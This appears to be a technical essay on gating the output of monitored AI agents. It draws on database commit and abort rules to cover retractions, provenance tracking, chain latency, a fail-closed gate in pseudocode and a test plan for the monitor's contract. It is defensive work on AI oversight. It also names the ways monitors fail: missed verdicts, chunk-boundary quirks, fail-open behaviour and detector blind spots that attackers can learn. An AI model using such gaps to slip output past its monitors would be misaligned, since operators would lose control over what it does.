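Transaction 2 used a value that is no longer valid, so the database has to abort it too and set y back to 1. This is called a cascading abort. In an example from UNSW's *Schedule Properties*, one transaction's abort forces a second to abort, which forces a third to abort, although the first and third share no data.

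If transaction 2 commits before transaction 1 aborts, the database must either leave y at 3, a result based on a withdrawn value, or reverse a change that was supposed to be permanent. Bernstein and colleagues call an execution recoverable if it avoids this dilemma by having each transaction commit only after every transaction it read from has committed. Transaction 2 can still read x early, but its commit has to wait.

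A stricter rule prevents cascades by letting transactions read only committed values. Some transactions then have to wait to read, so fewer can run at once. Databases usually use this rule anyway, because otherwise they would have to track which transactions read which values, and one abort could force any number of others.

### The matching rule for monitored output

An agent's output is like an uncommitted change. A retraction corresponds to an abort, and the end of the allowed verdict lateness corresponds to a commit. Clearing the output doesn't commit it, since the monitor can still withdraw it. The rule for consumers is therefore that **a consumer must not make anything permanent based on output that may still be retracted.**

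The argument for transaction 2 also applies to a consumer of monitored output. Suppose a consumer makes a result permanent at 12:05, and at 12:06 the monitor retracts the text the result was based on. The consumer must either keep a result based on retracted text or reverse something it had treated as irreversible.

If a result uses outputs O₁ to Oₙ, and F(Oᵢ) is the time at which Oᵢ becomes final, the earliest safe time to make the result permanent is

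P = max F(Oᵢ), taken over every output the result uses.

A summary might use three paragraphs that the monitor cleared at 12:00:02, 12:00:05 and 12:00:09. If the allowed verdict lateness is 10 minutes, the summary has to stay reversible until 12:10:09. Before then, the consumer can't send an email based on it, delete the records needed to undo it, or tell another program that it is final.

The consumer can read the output and start work at any time, as long as it can undo that work. If it waits until the output is final, it never has to undo anything, but it starts at least 10 minutes later.

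*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) contains computer-checked proofs of a similar guarantee for several agents that share data. The guarantee is that every committed read took its value from a committed write that still stands.

The comparison with databases is limited because a database can commit a transaction without judging what its data means. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) treats an agent's whole run as a transaction that commits only if it meets the task's conditions and preserves certain rules about meaning. A safety verdict could be one of these conditions, but the detector that produces it can be wrong.

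### What each consumer may do

| Consumer | Unjudged | Cleared | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | Show it only if the operator accepts the exposure, and mark it as unchecked | Show it normally, but remain able to remove it | Show it and delete the removal records |
| Database | Store it where ordinary queries can't find it | Let programs read it along with its state and source | Add it to permanent records and exports |
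| Another model | Read it only for work that the system can discard | Read it, and keep the new output open to retraction | Use it without tracking |
| Tool with outside effects | Prepare the call but don't run it | Run it if a later action can undo or correct it | Run it even if it is irreversible |

A person at a screen is the hardest consumer to protect, because software can't track what they do with the information. Bernstein and colleagues describe a user who reads one transaction's output before it commits, then types something based on it into another transaction. If the first transaction aborts, the second should too, but the database has no record of the connection. They blame the user, who should have waited for a message confirming the commit. Chatbot users are unlikely to wait. The interface can help by marking unjudged text and disabling its "send" and "export" buttons until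 the monitor clears it.

The database could instead hold back all output until the commit. This fails if the program has to ask the user something partway through. An agent that asks "Which order should I cancel?" needs an answer before it can continue, so the user must see the question before it is final. The interface could show the question as soon as the monitor clears it. If the monitor later retracts it, the agent should discard the answer and ask again. Bernstein and colleagues give the same advice for a restarted transaction, since the data may have changed and the user might now answer differently.

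In a database, unjudged output is safer in a separate table than in a shared one with a column that records each row's state, because older programs may ignore the column and read everything. Exports should normally wait until the output is final, since the recipient may have no way to apply a retraction.

When a second model reads the output, the text it writes has an effective state equal to the lowest among its own state and those of its inputs. The states, from lowest to highest, are unjudged, cleared and final. For example, if a model summarizes an unjudged paragraph and the detectors clear the summary, the summary still counts as unjudged for consumers.

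Even a tool that only looks things up can have an effect outside the operator's systems. If an agent searches the web for a leaked home address, it sends the address to the search company. Lookups based on output the monitor hasn't yet judged should therefore stay within the operator's own systems. A shop that sends confirmation emails as soon as they are cleared is knowingly breaking the rule, so the operator should decide on such exceptions for each tool in advance.

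### Tracking what came from what

A retraction has to reach everything a consumer has built on the withdrawn text. This requires a record of each item's sources. Suppose a company's agents produce these items, and the monitor then retracts characters 401 to 600 of response 8812:

| Item | Sources | After the retraction |
|---|---|---|
| Summary A | Response 8812, characters 1–600 | Withdrawn |
| Report B | Summary A and last month's sales figures | Withdrawn |
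| Email draft C | Report B | Withdrawn |
| Chart D | Response 8812, characters 700–900 | Stands |

The consumer first searches for items whose sources overlap the withdrawn range and finds Summary A. It then searches for items that used Summary A, and continues until it finds nothing new. If the retraction came with replacement text, the agents can rebuild the three withdrawn items in order. Each rebuilt item needs a new version number and its own verdict.

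The software around the model should keep these records, because a model asked to list its sources may omit or invent one. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes having an orchestrator, a conventional program that coordinates the agents, record everything each task reads and writes. To abort a task, the orchestrator undoes the task's writes and any tasks that read them, while unrelated tasks continue. Task identifiers nest, so it can undo a subagent's work without undoing the parent's. The paper leaves open whether an abort should cover a whole task, a single tool call or something in between.

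It is hard to tell which parts of its context a model used. The safe choice is to count everything in the context as a source, but this leads to many unnecessary retractions. If an agent's context contains 200 cleared outputs and each independently has a 1% chance of a later retraction, the chance that at least one retraction affects the agent's work is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. Giving each task only the outputs it needs lowers this chance, as does waiting for the outputs to become final.

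Developers have little published experience with rollback to draw on. In the survey *Always-On Agents*, the share of works with any rollback mechanism rose from zero before 2025 to 9.5% in 2026, but none of the works reported how often recovery from corrupted data succeeded or what resources it required.

### How lag adds up along a chain

Agents often work in a chain, with each one using the output of the one before. Suppose each of four agents works for 20 seconds, the verdict on its output takes another 3 seconds, and the allowed verdict lateness is 10 minutes. The total time depends on the state the output must reach before the next agent starts:

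| Each agent starts when its input is | Last output cleared after | Last output final after |
|---|---|---|
| Unjudged | 83 s | 11 min 23 s |
| Cleared | 92 s | 11 min 32 s |
| Final | 31 min 32 s | 41 min 32 s |

In general, with k agents that each work for w seconds, a lag of ℓ seconds and an allowed lateness of L seconds, the last output is final after

- kw + ℓ + L seconds if agents read unjudged output,
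- k(w + ℓ) + L seconds if they read cleared output,
- k(w + ℓ + L) seconds if they read only final output.

Reading cleared output is usually the best choice for a chain. Here it takes only 9 seconds longer than reading unjudged output, and no agent starts work on text that the detectors are about to reject. The allowed lateness counts only once because the lateness periods for the four outputs overlap.

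These figures assume that every monitor allows the same 10 minutes. If the first agent's output can be retracted for an hour because a person reviews it, the fourth agent's 10 minutes will end long before that hour does. A consumer that relied only on the fourth agent's monitor would treat the result as final too early. The consumer should wait for a "final" message for the result and for every output the result depends on. Each agent in the chain therefore has to pass these messages on, along with any retractions.

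### A gate in pseudocode

The gate below holds text and tool calls until they are cleared. It fails closed, and for simplicity it leaves out replacement text.

```
start:
    held = empty queue; watermark = 0
    closed = false; length = unknown

on output(item):
    if closed or item overlaps a withdrawn range: discard item
    else:
        add item to held and start its timer
        if item is a tool call: request_partial_check()

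on verdict(detector, range, result):
    record that detector has judged range
    if result is unsafe:
        close("unsafe")
        withdraw(range)
    watermark = max(watermark, lowest position of any required detector)
    release()

on retraction(range, version):
    if version is newer than the last one applied to range:
        save version
        withdraw(range)

on timeout(item):
    if item is still in held: close("no verdict")

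on end(total):
    length = total
    request_partial_check()
    release()

close(reason):
    closed = true
    discard everything in held
    report reason to the agent and the operator

withdraw(range):
    save range as withdrawn
    discard held items that overlap range
    send a retraction for released items that overlap range

release():
    while not closed and the first held item ends at or before watermark:
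        release that item and record who received it
    if not closed and watermark equals length: report "complete"
```

Requesting a partial check prevents the deadlock described earlier, in which the agent waits for a verdict and the detector waits for more text. If the verdict on a delete tool call doesn't arrive in time, the files stay intact and the agent receives "no verdict" instead of "unsafe".

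The gate has to process the verdict before it releases the item. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) describes a filter built on the same principle. Once two forbidden text patterns have both appeared in a response, the filter withholds the chunk that completes the second pattern and everything after it.

A timer that is too short would stop harmless work whenever the monitor got busy. In the earlier queueing model, the detector can judge 100 chunks a second. When 95 chunks arrive each second, about one check in 22,000 takes longer than 2 seconds, but at 99 arrivals, 14% do. A gate with a 2-second timer would therefore stop very few streams at the lower load and a great many at the higher one.

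To hold an action until it is final, the gate would start a second timer when the watermark passes the action. It would release the action when that timer expires, unless a retraction arrives first.

### Why silence is not clearance

The gate waits for a verdict from every required detector because a consumer that receives only warnings can't distinguish a detector that found no problem from one that has crashed, fallen behind or been switched off.

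A consumer also can't assume that monitoring is complete when the text ends. Azure can send its last annotation after the model has finished generating, and Wang and colleagues specify that FreoStream's monitoring ends only when its slower second model has returned every pending judgment.

A monitor can make the absence of a verdict more informative by sending its watermark at regular intervals, as Borealis does with its boundary messages. If the messages keep arriving but the watermark does not advance, the monitor is running but a verdict is missing.

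### Why clearance is not safety

Suppose an agent produces 10,000 outputs, 20 of them harmful, and the detector catches 90% of the harmful ones. It flags 18 and clears 2. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless outputs, it clears 9,882 in total. Harmful outputs make up about one in 5,000 of those cleared, down from one in 500 before the check.

That is a large improvement, but it may not be enough for a consumer that uses many outputs. A program that acts on 500 cleared outputs, drawn at random, has about a 10% chance of acting on at least one that is harmful. An attacker who has learned what the detector misses can raise that chance much further.

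Harm can also build up across text that looks acceptable piece by piece. Wei and colleagues apply their token-level detector to a 236-token response that offers ten suggestions for politely worded ridicule. The risk score rises as the suggestions accumulate and first exceeds the threshold at token 105. The gate withholds the text from that token on, but the first 104 tokens, which include four of the suggestions, have already gone out. A consumer therefore needs a way to remove text it has already received, even if all of that text passed a check.

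### What the monitor's contract should contain

Consumers can follow these rules only if they know what the monitor guarantees. The monitor's operator should publish a contract that covers the items below, and the operator and consumers should both test it. For most tests, the operator can configure the detectors to flag a harmless marker phrase, so nobody has to produce dangerous text.

| Item | What the contract should specify | How to test it |
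|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Which text, tools and agents the monitor checks | Put the marker phrase in the arguments of every tool, including hosted ones |
| Required detectors | Which verdicts the watermark depends on | Switch off one detector; the watermark should stop, or its list of detectors should change |
| Positions | The unit and the starting point | Send text with emoji and line breaks, then compare the flagged range with the marker's true position |
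| Order | The watermark never moves back, and objections arrive before any watermark that covers them | Replay a recorded stream with verdicts in random order |
| Lag | The limit in characters or seconds, and the load at which it holds | Measure the time from marker to warning at normal and peak load |
| Retractions | The message format, the allowed verdict lateness and the signal for "final" | Send retractions twice, in reverse order, and just before and after the deadline |
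| Failure | Whether the monitor fails open or closed, and how it reports this | Cut off the detectors during a response |
| End of stream | The marker that gives the total length | Place the marker phrase in the last few words, then break the connection before the end |
| Policy version | The set of rules that applies to a stream | Change the rules halfway through a response |
| Accuracy | Miss and false alarm rates, and the data behind them | Run the detectors on labelled examples from the consumer's own traffic |

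The failure test should check each response's content as well as its status code, because Azure's unfiltered responses and Anthropic's refusals both arrive with code 200.

The contract must also specify who acts on a verdict. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the detector labels a user's prompt and the surrounding software determines whether to interrupt the conversation. If a consumer's developer expects the monitor to stop the stream, and the monitor's operator expects the consumer to stop it, the stream may continue despite an "unsafe" verdict.

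Frost recommends using the same policy version throughout a stream. If a backup monitor takes over partway through, it has to reread the stored text from the beginning under that version. Otherwise, it would miss a pattern that had only partly appeared when it took over.

Frost also shows how to test a monitor that works in chunks. The tests split sample texts in different places, including between every pair of adjacent characters in the known violations. After each chunk, they compared the filter's decision with the result from a slow reference program that rescanned the whole text. The Python and TypeScript versions of the filter, which Frost's own company uses, matched the reference in all 101,653 cases.

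Chunking can still affect the verdict even when the filter and the reference agree. One of Frost's sample rules forbids the whole words "color" and "shape" in the same response. If "color" has already appeared, the filter allows "shapes" when it arrives as one chunk. If "shape" arrives first and the "s" comes in the next chunk, the filter blocks the response because the text ends in the whole word "shape" when it is checked. The reference makes the same decision, so the test passes. A separate test should therefore split the same text in different ways and compare the verdicts.

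Tests like these can show that a monitor follows its rules, but measuring how much harm it misses requires labelled examples. A small sample gives only a rough answer. If a detector catches 18 of 20 harmful examples, its true catch rate could plausibly be from 68% to 99%. If it catches 450 of 500, the range narrows to about 87% to 93%. The operator should repeat the measurement whenever the model, the detectors or the policy changes.
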